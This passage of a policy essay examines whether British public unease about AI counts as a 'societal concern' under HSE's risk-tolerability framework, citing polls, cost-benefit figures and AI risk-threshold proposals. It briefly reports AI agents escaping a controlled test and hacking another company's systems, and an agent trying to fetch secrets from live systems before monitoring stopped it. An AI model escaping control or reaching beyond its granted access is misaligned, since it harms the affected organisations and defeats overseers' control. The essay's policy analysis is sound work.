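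In his reply, *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein agreed that culture influences what people fear, but thought it was mostly one more source of false beliefs. A person who thinks a chemical kills thousands when it kills two is wrong, whatever led her to think so. He argued that democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their factual mistakes.

Both sides want values to count, but they disagree about whether anyone can separate values from factual beliefs in practice. The citizens' experiment suggests that researchers sometimes can, because participants gave priority to deaths caused by negligence even when they knew the numbers. This is harder outside an experiment. Someone who distrusts the nuclear industry may also distrust whoever supplies the correct figures, so an official cannot easily find out what that person would want if they believed the figures.

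Kahan's argument is also a problem for people who want to give fear more weight. If fear of a technology expresses one group's view of how society should work, a regulator that acts on it sides with that group against the others. Ignoring the fear may equally favour the technology's supporters. The plurality objection therefore applies here too, which suggests that such disputes need open political argument more than a better survey.

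A government that follows public concern can neglect larger risks. In *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 managers and experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the risks from 31 environmental problems and found that the agency's priorities matched public opinion more closely than their own estimates of risk. The agency put a great deal of effort into hazardous waste sites, whose risks the experts ranked fairly low, and little into indoor radon, which they ranked high.

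A critic can read this as proof that fear distorts spending, and the neglect of radon probably did lead to deaths. A defender can say that an agency carrying out laws passed by Congress ought to reflect what voters care about. The experts deliberately left out whether people ran the risks by choice and whether the risks were fairly shared, both of which Slovic thought important, so their ranking was incomplete. These points could help justify the effort on waste sites, which companies had imposed on their neighbours, but they do little to excuse the neglect of radon, which harms people who don't know it is in their homes.

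### Vagueness and discretion

By 2002, researchers working for HSE had called "societal concerns" a nebulous term. *Government policy on the management of risk* (2006), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Economic Affairs, made a wider complaint about the language of risk regulation. It recommended that the government define terms such as ALARP, "gross disproportion" and "the precautionary principle" more clearly, or replace them with specific requirements, because vague terms could make people too cautious. In a 2010 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Health and Safety*, Lord Taverne called the precautionary principle either too obvious to need stating, too vague to be useful, or harmful to progress.

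Judges have criticised the same vocabulary. One judgment in a 2011 case in the UK's highest court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law (Nail 2025, *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*). The problem the Lords identified was still unresolved 20 years later, when the government promised in 2026 to define the term for the nuclear industry.

This complaint applies more strongly to "societal concerns" than to ALARP. Courts have discussed what is reasonably practicable since 1949, and an employer can look up their decisions. Employers have no comparable body of cases on when a concern is strong enough to justify a new rule.

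An HSE method for judging major accidents shows how much can depend on an official's choice. Spackman's review describes work by two HSE specialists, Hirst and Carter, who wanted a quick way to compare dangerous sites in 2002. An ordinary calculation multiplies the yearly frequency of each possible size of accident by the number of deaths, N, and adds up the results. Hirst and Carter raised N to the power of 1.4 so that large accidents would count for more.

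The choice of power makes a great difference. An accident that kills 50 people counts as 50 in the ordinary calculation, as about 239 with a power of 1.4, and as 2,500 with the power of 2 that other analysts had used (own calculation). Hirst and Carter chose 1.4 because it multiplied the weight of most sites they expected to see by between 1 and 10, a range they believed was reasonable. Spackman praised their competence but pointed out that they had no evidence of what the public would prefer. They relied on a widely held view that big accidents deserve more weight, but chose the number themselves.

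The reasons for such weights are not always respectable. In 2003 a peer told the House of Lords that he had once asked a minister why officials valued preventing a death more highly when many people died together. The minister replied that ministers disliked the publicity. In the same debate the government said it was moving towards a single standard for road and rail, a move Spackman thought inconsistent with HSE's method.

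Discretion can also let in pressure from organised groups. Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin's *The Government of Risk* (2001) compared nine British systems of risk regulation, including those for dangerous dogs, pesticide residues and radon. The influence of organised interests explained the size and style of these systems better than public opinion did. Many of the regulators interviewed for the book thought that responding to opinion meant listening to protesters and organised critics, not finding out what most people wanted. Nine systems are too few to prove a general rule, and HSE ran only two of them, but the finding suggests that "public concern" can in practice be the concern of whoever complains most effectively.

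Regulators can answer much of this objection by being more precise. The tool in HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* is meant to make officials state explicitly how they assess public concerns, so that others can challenge the assessment. Officials still have to choose the scores, but they also use discretion when they choose a VPF or a discount rate, and few critics want to abolish those. Vagueness is therefore a fault in how HSE has used the idea, although a serious one for a firm that must pay for a rule and cannot tell what would have justified it.

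Spackman's own remedy was to replace the single term with five kinds of concern, each needing a different response.

| Kind of concern | An example Spackman gives | The response he advises |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ethical preferences | Children deserve more protection than adults | Identify them and include them in policy |
| Institutional self-interest | A monopoly citing safety to win approval for investment | Judge the evidence and disregard the motive |
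| Single-interest campaigns | Groups formed by victims of rail accidents | Judge the evidence and disregard the motive |
| Conflicting world views | Genetically modified crops | State the government's view of the public good and argue for it |
| Public anger or anxiety | The 2002 scare about acrylamide in food cooked at high temperatures | Explain the evidence and bring the discussion back to it |

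Under this scheme, only shared ethical preferences would regularly lead to stricter rules. Most of what HSE calls societal concern would instead prompt an investigation, an argument or an explanation.

### Users and citizens

Spackman wanted regulators to keep cost-benefit analysis as the starting point in difficult cases. He accepted that money values could never capture every important consideration, but found nothing in the debate over societal concerns that reduced the need for the method. The analysis could also include some of those concerns. For example, if research showed how much more people wanted to spend on protecting children, analysts could use a higher value for preventing a child's death.

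Spackman adopted Wolff's distinction between users and citizens. As a citizen, a passenger may want the railway to meet a higher safety standard than she would pay for as a user. Spackman thought choice and control have little effect on what people will pay to reduce their own risk, but a large effect on whether they want the government to regulate an activity at all. This is why people accept regulation of a ladder's design but not of how they climb it at home. He criticised HSE for treating choice and control as matters of individual risk.

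Wolff thought citizens might reasonably want to spend more on preventing a death caused by negligence. Spackman disagreed. He saw no case for spending more on prevention than the people at risk would pay, because blame emerges only after an accident, when newspapers are looking for a culprit. He also found no moral reason to demand higher standards from careless landlords than from careless employers.

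His limit is hard to defend on his own terms. He thought HSE's regulation should aim to reflect people's "informed and considered preferences", and citizens have such preferences just as users do. If informed citizens still want more spent on preventing negligent deaths after seeing the costs, his aim would support them. He came close to conceding this over train protection, where he said it was a moot point whether the demand was media pressure to resist or a considered view of what a civilised society requires, and he wanted more research on such cases.

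How a regulator gauges public opinion then matters a great deal. Spackman reports a study for the rail industry by the risk consultants Elliott and Taig (2003), who interviewed authorities on safety and ethics. Many interviewees warned that media coverage and self-selected respondents were misleading guides to public opinion. By that standard, the consultation that HSE cited to show societal concern about adventure centres was weak evidence, because only people who chose to reply took part.

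Elliott and Taig also thought the railway industry had misunderstood the public. It answered every complaint by trying to reduce the risk further, when people wanted competent managers and a say in how to balance safety against cost and performance. They mentioned citizens' juries, in which a small group of ordinary people hears evidence before giving a view. A jury on train protection could have heard that £500 million would save about 50 lives on the railway or at least 500 on the roads, and then said which it preferred and why.

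## Does public unease about advanced AI fit the definition?

Opinion polls can show what people worry about and how steady the worry is. They cannot settle by themselves whether AI raises a societal concern in HSE's sense, because the definition depends on the political response that would follow if the harm occurred. People in Britain worry about AI's effects on jobs and privacy and its use in fraud and fake images, and many have already encountered these problems. They also worry, at least when a pollster raises the subject, that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) could escape human control or even destroy humanity.

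### Jobs, privacy and fakes

The most careful recent survey is *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, with funding from the public research funder UKRI. The researchers invited 5,650 people from a randomly recruited panel, and 3,513 UK residents responded in October and November 2024. Random recruitment makes the results a better guide to public opinion than a poll of volunteers would be.

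The later survey covered eight specific uses of AI, including six from the 2022/23 survey. People saw about as much benefit as before but were more concerned. Benefits outweighed concerns for five of the six uses in the earlier survey, but for only three in the later one. Concern about using AI to assess who qualifies for welfare benefits rose from 44% to 59%. The share who said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%.

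Many people also said they had already encountered harm from AI. The most common kinds were false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) and deepfakes (58%), which are realistic fake images, audio or video. These figures are rough because fraud victims often cannot tell whether the criminal used AI.

The science department, DSIT, published the fourth wave of the government's own tracker, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, in December 2024, well before the events of 2026. In a separate annual DSIT survey that ran from November 2025 to March 2026, 74% of adults were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate, and 47% saw easier access to information or advice as a benefit.

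Jobs are a common worry. Opinium polled the public in April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Seven in ten people were worried about the economic effects, six in ten thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, and one in five expected it to cause civil unrest, according to the college's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). People seem less sure that their own jobs are in danger. Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that one in three people think AI could put their job at risk, including nearly half of adults under 50.

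Public concern has not stopped people from using AI. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published in October 2026, reports that half of Britons use AI every week and that concern centres on privacy and trust.

### Catastrophe and loss of control

Answers about catastrophe depend heavily on the question asked. In December 2025 YouGov asked Britons whether they were concerned that AI could threaten humanity. Public First, polling for the news outlet Politico, asked about the size of the risk. It surveyed more than 2,000 adults online in each of six countries between 13 and 15 September 2026, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité par l’IA*, and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* gives the British results. Censuswide asked 2,000 British adults about handing control to AI agents,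 which are systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* does not name a sponsor for that poll. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published in the week of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, includes an older question.

| Poll | What people said | Share of Britons |
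|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2025 | They are concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity | 75% |
| Public First, September 2026 | There is at least a "moderate" risk that AI will destroy humanity | Nearly two-thirds |
| Censuswide | They consider AI a "threat to humanity" | 19% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Their first thought about AI is the risk to humanity's survival | 18% |

The gap between 75% and 19% is too wide to be a change of mind. "Concerned" is ambiguous, as a contributor to the online discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* pointed out about a similar YouGov question. Someone may be very concerned about human extinction because it would be so terrible, yet think it very unlikely. Public First's question is clearer because it asks about the risk itself, but "moderate" could mean one chance in three or one in a thousand. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*,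 a Ukrainian report of the poll, adds that an average of 12% across the six countries thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In each country, between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or non-existent.

Most Britons will therefore agree that catastrophe is possible when a pollster suggests it, but far fewer raise it themselves. In 2023 half of Britons thought first of the effects on everyday life, such as jobs. The same person can also have both worries. In open-ended interviews for YouGov, one man feared that a criminal could fake a child's voice to frighten a parent, then added that he was concerned about loss of control.

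Support for slowing down is steadier. In Public First's poll, 51% of Britons thought AI was already good enough and wanted a pause in development to reduce the risks, the highest share in the six countries. According to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, an Opinium poll in September 2026, which used different wording, found that 37% wanted to pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place and another 18% wanted to stop development altogether, a total of 55%.

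Support for regulation is broader still. Opinium found that 69% wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less. TechRound reports Ada Lovelace Institute polling in which 89% supported an independent regulator with powers of enforcement. But like the Americans who told Slovic's team they wanted strict controls, these respondents gave up nothing by saying yes. Public First came nearer to a real trade-off by asking whether people would let their own country fall behind in exchange for safer AI, and about 53% of Britons said they would.

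People can agree on regulating AI for different reasons. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, funded by philanthropic donors, surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025 and held five focus groups. It concluded that Britons think about AI in at least six distinct ways, each with its own hopes and limits.

### Does the worry last?

General unease has lasted for several years. In June 2026 Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 adults for King's College London, and 52% thought AI had more risks than benefits, up slightly from 48% in October 2023. The level also depends on how the survey is done. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, cites an Office for National Statistics figure of only 38%. A survey that lets people say the risks and benefits are equal will usually produce a lower figure than one that pushes them to choose.

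The polling on fear of catastrophe has more gaps. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival* (2023) reports that in 2016, 5% of Britons named robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. The share changed little until 2023, then rose by 10 points after ChatGPT had become widely known and senior researchers had publicly compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The 2025 and 2026 polls used different questions, so they do not show whether this fear has grown since.

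#### Warnings and incidents

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*, which reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll. People could reasonably have become more worried after this. The incident had what Kasperson and colleagues called signal value whether or not anyone was hurt, because it showed that a leading developer could lose control of its agents without noticing.

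The polls do not show that the incident caused the unease. Three-quarters of Britons were already concerned about a threat to humanity from AI in December 2025. In June 2026, 42% told Deltapoll that they deliberately limited their use of AI, mostly because of privacy and security. In the United States, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way (own calculation), so the rise could be chance.

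Insiders' warnings seem to have had a more visible effect. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. His former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That month, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presented its findings as a response to a week of such warnings. In Opinium's poll, almost one in four people said the warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it. There is some reason to doubt that answer, because people are not always good at explaining their own behaviour and many were cutting back before September.

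The warnings are also hard to separate from the incidents. The insiders had presumably heard about the escaped agents, and journalists reported both together. The polls took place only days or weeks after the warnings, too soon to rule out a passing reaction, which HSE says it should not follow. The value people placed on rail safety also rose after the Ladbroke Grove crash, and nobody measured how long the rise lasted. Pollsters could test whether the present worry lasts by repeating the same questions in a month without new warnings or incidents.

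The incident is good evidence that developers' controls can fail, as people who distrust the companies suspect. It is much weaker evidence for the fear that AI could kill large numbers of people, since getting into a company's computers falls far short of that.

### The framework's features one by one

HSE's list of features that hazards of societal concern tend to share is a more direct test than the polls. The table adds unfamiliarity and the likely political response, which HSE discusses elsewhere. The table also separates harms people already encounter from a catastrophe, because the two match different features.

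| Feature | Jobs, privacy and fakes | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Many deaths in one event | Does not fit | Nobody knows whether AI could cause one |
| Hard to judge by intuition | Fits in part | Fits |
| Vulnerable groups exposed | Fits | Everyone exposed alike |
| Uneven sharing of risks and benefits | Fits | Fits in part |
| Later generations bear more of the risk | Nobody knows | Fits in an unusual way |
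| New and unfamiliar | Fits less each year | Fits |
| Likely political response | Fits | Fits, except for extinction |

#### Many deaths

Losing a job or falling for a fake video can ruin a life, but these harms affect people one at a time. Specialists disagree about whether AI could kill many people at once. HSE's one numerical criterion, the Canvey Island limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths, does not help. If that limit shrank in proportion to the number killed, it would be 1 in 7 billion a year for an event that killed all of Britain's roughly 70 million people (own calculation), and no engineer could show that any technology met it.

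#### Difficulty of judging the threat

People can judge some everyday uses of AI from experience, but not uses they have never heard of. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 93% of respondents knew about driverless cars, but only 18% knew that officials could use AI to assess claims for welfare benefits. Lay people have almost no basis for judging the risk of an AI catastrophe. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day learns little about what a more capable system could do if it escaped from a test.

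#### Vulnerable groups and uneven sharing

Public unease about AI fits the definition most clearly when it concerns everyday harms. In the same survey, 39% of the public were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. Both groups were also more worried about false accusations. People on lower incomes were less likely to think that the benefits of AI outweighed their concerns, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between the groups. The King's College London study found that people were particularly worried about young people and entry-level jobs.

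A catastrophe that killed everyone would affect people equally, but the benefits of taking the risk would be shared unequally, with the developers gaining first. Many of the people exposed would have had no say. Fortune (2026) described the existing controls as largely in the hands of the firms developing the technology. HSE notes that people tolerate a risk far less when others impose it on them, and 70% of Deltapoll's respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. A defender of the companies could reply that new medicines or cheaper services would reach almost everyone, so the risks and benefits would be shared less unevenly than they are for the neighbours of a waste site.

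#### Later generations

AI does not closely follow the pattern of nuclear waste, whose danger falls mostly on later generations. Hubinger's warning is about the next decade, so people alive now would bear the risk. Extinction would also harm later generations by preventing them from existing, but HSE's framework has no method for counting that harm. Nobody can yet tell whether lost jobs or productivity gains would matter more to people born later.

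#### Unfamiliarity

By late 2024, 40% of people had used a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Everyday AI is becoming as ordinary as rail travel, but a familiar technology can still raise societal concern, as trains do. The hazard that worries insiders remains unfamiliar because it comes from future systems, which may behave differently from those people use now.

#### Political response

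Politicians have begun to respond to public concern about AI, although no disaster has happened. In September 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the United Nations that international cooperation on AI would be central to Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The president of the European Commission backed calls for a slowdown. This attention alone does not meet HSE's definition, which also requires possible damage to the institutions that protect people.

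The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey gives the best evidence on whether the public would hold the state responsible for an AI accident. More than 75% of people thought it very important that the government or independent regulators, and not private companies alone, have powers over AI safety. People who expect the state to protect them would probably blame it if it failed. If AI agents shut down hospital computers and 60 patients died, the public would ask which authority had checked the system, and the answer could be very damaging to the state. An accident of that size would fit both strands of HSE's definition well.

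Human extinction fits the definition less well, because nobody would be left to lose confidence in the government. HSE wrote the definition for disasters that a society survives. Applying it to extinction means relying on the harm alone, or on the distrust people feel in advance.

Unease about jobs fits the definition poorly for a different reason. Redundancy is more an economic loss than an injury, like the fall in house prices near an airport, which HSE may leave to the political system. A wave of redundancies could still provoke a strong political response, so the worry may be a societal concern in the ordinary sense but not one for a safety regulator.

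### A low risk and an unmeasured one

In most of the British cases, officials had already measured a risk, such as that of rail travel or domestic gas, and found it low. The argument was about whether public concern could justify more protection than the measured risk did. There is no agreed estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of such catastrophes from which to work out a rate, as there is for train crashes and gas explosions.

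The figures people offer are personal judgements, and the framework would treat high and low ones very differently. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1 in 95 a year if the danger is spread evenly. Since everyone would die, that is also each person's individual risk, and it is more than 100 times HSE's upper limit for the public. If that estimate were right, the individual risk alone would put the activity in the unacceptable region, and HSE would not need to appeal to societal concern. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000,000 a year, the individual risk would be on the edge of the broadly acceptable region.

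Cost-benefit analysis has the same problem. With 70 million people in Britain, the lower figure means an average of 70 deaths a year, and the higher one about 730,000. At the 2001 VPF of £1 million, removing the danger would be worth either £70 million a year or about £730 billion (own calculation). An official could support almost any policy by choosing a risk estimate between the two. The VPF is also a poor guide at the higher figure, because it is a price for small risks.

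Unease about frontier AI cannot be called out of proportion to the risk, because there is no measured risk to compare it with. But the unease does not measure the risk either. If two-thirds of Britons see at least a moderate risk, that mostly shows what they have heard about AI.

AI is also unusual in that many of the alarming messages come from specialists. In Slovic's research, experts thought nuclear power much less risky than most lay people did, and HSE's usual difficulty was that sound assessments failed to reassure the public. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading American AI laboratories signed a letter asking for international coordination and slower development of the most advanced systems. The heads of several laboratories have also called for restraint, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for robust safeguards and a new regulatory regime led by the United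 States.

Their agreement is not decisive either. The signatories are a self-selected group, so the letter does not show what the other employees believe. The French developer Mistral has accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. In Public First's poll, 25.4% of French respondents thought the employees' warnings were marketing for the power of their products, while 49.2% thought they were sincere. Even sincere specialists may be wrong about a technology that has not been built yet.

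The shared worry also weakens public opinion as separate evidence. If people are afraid because of warnings from Hubinger and others, a poll of 2,000 people mostly reflects the specialists' judgement. A regulator would learn more by examining the specialists' reasons. The public can add its views on who should bear such a risk and whether the benefits are worth it, and those questions still matter when the probability is unknown.

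HSE can reassure a nervous passenger by saying how rarely trains crash, but for now it has no comparable figure for frontier AI. Its framework does allow precaution when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, and the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test is closer to such a reason than any opinion poll is.

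## Should unease about AI count, and who would weigh it?

A regulator that let public unease influence its rules on AI would be assuming that the unease is about features of the technology that matter, that somebody can gauge it, that the rules would deal with its cause instead of merely calming people, and that some public body has the power and standing to make them. In Britain the first of these assumptions is the easiest to defend and the last is the hardest.

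### What the unease is about

Some of the unease would be reasonable even if AI turned out to be fairly safe, because most people never agreed to the risk, and the developers who benefit first also decide whether their products are safe enough.

The complaint about self-assessment has the best evidence. Developers told MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which published the AI safety report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), that they would not release unsafe models. But companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Former employees also described commercial pressure, and contracts and financial arrangements that discourage staff from raising concerns.

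*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the safety policies that developers publish. One developer scored 4% on setting a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. Its policy ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the term, and gave no criteria for misalignment, the danger that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The score depends on the reviewers' marking scheme, but the policy would have these gaps under any scheme. People who live near a chemical works can look up the level of risk HSE will tolerate, but they cannot do the same for frontier AI.

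However, developers may gain from alarm, as Mistral has complained, and so may campaign groups, which attract money and attention when people are frightened. In 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which powerful companies shape the rules that govern them, the Society for Computers & Law reported. According to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*, the committee also thought the government's fears for human existence were exaggerated and that nearer dangers, such as cyber attacks, were more important. The incidents of 2026 support its emphasis on cyber attacks, but developers also lost control of their own systems in those incidents, which makes the fears for human existence harder to dismiss.

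Spackman advised regulators to disregard motives and examine the evidence. That is harder for frontier AI than for gas mains, because the developers hold most of the evidence. To follow his advice, a regulator would need the power to make developers hand over test results and let outsiders examine their models. Suspicion about motives is therefore a reason to grant that power, regardless of who is exaggerating.

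The distrust can also extend to public bodies. In September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest". She did not allege that he had done anything improper. Even so, whoever weighs public unease about AI companies will need to be visibly independent of them.

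### Gauging it

The polls show that most people want more regulation, but not what kind they want. A group using Mansfield's method could score AI separately for lack of choice, unfairness, dread and distrust. The scores might show whether people mainly want independent checks, better information or less AI. His warning against describing a hazard in a leading way would matter greatly, because specialists disagree about what the hazard is.

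People may also want a stronger response to AI without trusting governments to provide it. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that American voters were significantly more likely than AI experts to want development slowed or paused, but trusted governments less to manage the risk. A government would have to enforce any slowdown, so a regulator that acted on the public's concern would also have to deal with its lower trust.

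Fears may also fade, while a law made in response to them may last for decades. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* By early December he had promised to take personal charge of Britain's response. A cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from government scientists seem to have persuaded him. Political attention that grows this quickly can also shrink quickly.

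Parliament could allow for this by giving a rule an expiry date, so that it lapsed unless MPs renewed it. This might be useful, given the long survival of adventure centre licensing. An expiry date would also give officials a reason to repeat the survey questions and find out whether the concern had lasted.

### Whether a rule would deal with the worry

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a law requiring a safety check only before public release would have reassured customers without preventing the attack. The table lists some common worries, with rules that might address their causes and rules that might only reassure people.

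| Worry | A rule that could deal with the cause | A rule that might only reassure |
|---|---|---|
| Developers judge their own systems | Independent checks, with guaranteed access to models | A duty to publish a safety policy the company wrote itself |
| Agents escape during tests | Controls on training and testing, and compulsory reports of near misses | A check just before public release |
| People never agreed to the risk | Ministers set the limit and answer to Parliament for it | A warning label |
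| AI treats someone unfairly | A right to know that AI was used and to challenge the decision | A voluntary code of ethics |

The government's main legislative response has been to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, an amendment of 19 October 2026 would help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Later regulations would set out the details after consultation with industry.

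Critics disagree about the AI clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, with little scrutiny by Parliament. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks it is too narrow. It lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but he objects that many businesses never had such oversight. His own security company, HelmGuard, monitored its agents and found one trying to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. HelmGuard's defences stopped it, so there was no incident, and under the Bill reporting such a near miss would be voluntary. Miller has a commercial interest in monitoring, but near misses are among the best evidence for a hazard with no record of disasters.

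#### The cost of delay

A rule that slowed AI would also delay its benefits. Using OECD estimates, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion to annual output each year and leave the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. If a rule delayed these gains by a month, output would be up to £3.2 billion lower in each following year.

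If officials valued each death prevented at £2.5 million, as the housing department did in 2024, the rule would need to cut the yearly chance of a disaster that killed everyone in Britain by about 1 in 55,000 to be worth its cost (own calculation). Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% within a decade would think this easy to achieve. Someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000,000 a year would think it impossible, because a rule cannot remove more risk than exists. The calculation leaves out any new medicines the rule might delay and any smaller disasters it might prevent.

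Smith argues that regulation already delays British access to new models, which defenders need in order to find flaws before attackers do. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain has no law specific to frontier AI, so other laws or commercial decisions probably explain the British figure.

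The committee argues the opposite, that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, so safeguards would bring the benefits sooner. This may be true of a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system, but it fits individuals less well, since half of Britons already use AI every week despite their worries.

### Proposals to apply tolerability of risk to AI

Several researchers want frontier AI to have something like HSE's limits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk from AI systems that society is willing to accept. It proposes that this tolerance eventually be expressed as a number, as in other high-risk industries, and that regulators set it through "democratically legitimate processes". Until they do, it recommends that developers consult the public and justify any departure from other industries' norms. Developers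 now set a tolerance implicitly through the precautions they choose, and most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

Counting the total risk would improve on HSE's method, which applies the limit on risk to the public to each activity separately. Few people live near five chemical plants, but every developer of frontier AI could put everyone at risk.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies ALARP to safety cases, the structured arguments an operator makes to show that a system is safe for a particular use. An ordinary assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If the harm is the end of humanity, the severity seems infinite, so even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk, and careful and reckless developers get the same result. On this account, ALARP eases the problem because a developer may stop adding precautions once their cost is grossly disproportionate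 to the improvement in safety.

Used alone, this uses only the middle of HSE's triangle. A developer with no upper limit on risk, and not answerable to a court, could declare almost any remaining risk too expensive to reduce. Counting deaths also avoids the infinity. A disaster that would kill all 70 million people in Britain, with a 1 in 1 billion chance of happening each year, causes 0.07 deaths a year on average. At £2.5 million per death, removing that risk would be worth £175,000 a year (own calculation). Like HSE's framework, this calculation leaves out later generations.

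Most developers use different tests. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they usually set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model triggers extra safeguards. Many also rely on "marginal risk", the amount of risk a new model adds to a chosen baseline. Unlike HSE's limits, that baseline can move with each release, so the total risk can grow without anyone noticing. Suppose that each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the best one already available. After 25 releases that each passed the test, the risk could be nearly 11 times as high as at the start (own calculation).

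The main doubt among supporters of risk limits is about measurement. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that a stated level of risk is more principled than a list of dangerous abilities but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define how much risk is too much, and they would give risk thresholds a larger role if risk estimates improved. They therefore accept the idea of a limit like HSE's but object to using it directly now.

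Another difficulty is that a risk is "tolerable" in HSE's sense only while someone can keep controlling it. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and nobody can reliably recall these models once copies have spread widely. Society can therefore decide whether to tolerate such a model only before its release.

#### Who should set the limit

These proposals mostly borrow HSE's limits and tests and leave out societal concern. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to including it, warning that a system that works worse for some groups may cause deep resentment and a loss of trust in institutions. It opposes leaving risk tolerances to industry alone, and it cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible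 to halt development or deployment when a model crossed one. Experts quoted in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) doubted that companies facing competition would stop, and one concern was that thresholds could become a box-ticking exercise.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI technologists are setting risk tolerances without democratic deliberation. It draws on Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who studied how societies accept risk and observed that autocratic and military organisations give too much weight to the regime's welfare and too little to individual risk. An appeal to society's interests can therefore weaken protection, for instance if a government accepts more danger to stay ahead of a rival country. In HSE's framework, by contrast, societal concern adds protection, and the limits on individual risk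 still apply.

### What unease could justify at each point of entry

Unease alone is enough reason to hold an inquiry, and in Britain it has already helped to start one. In October 2026 MPs opened a long-term inquiry into AI after a week of "high-profile public friction", whistleblower testimony and resignations, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The inquiry may show whether people are right to worry.

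Unease adds less when officials decide how much weight to give to consequences, because precaution can justify extra weight whether or not the public is worried. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reported that the government's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister at the end of November that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though the institute stressed that it was highly uncertain about this. Such a warning is a better reason to plan for bad outcomes than a poll is. Public concern can still widen the range of harms that officials consider to include, for example, a facial recognition system wrongly identifying someone as a thief, which a plan for runaway AI would not address.

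Distrust of developers who assess themselves is a good reason to use a stricter legal instrument. The AI equivalents of HSE's notification and safety cases would be duties to report incidents and to have safety claims independently checked. Both would be a fairly small burden for a careful developer and would produce evidence that the public now lacks.

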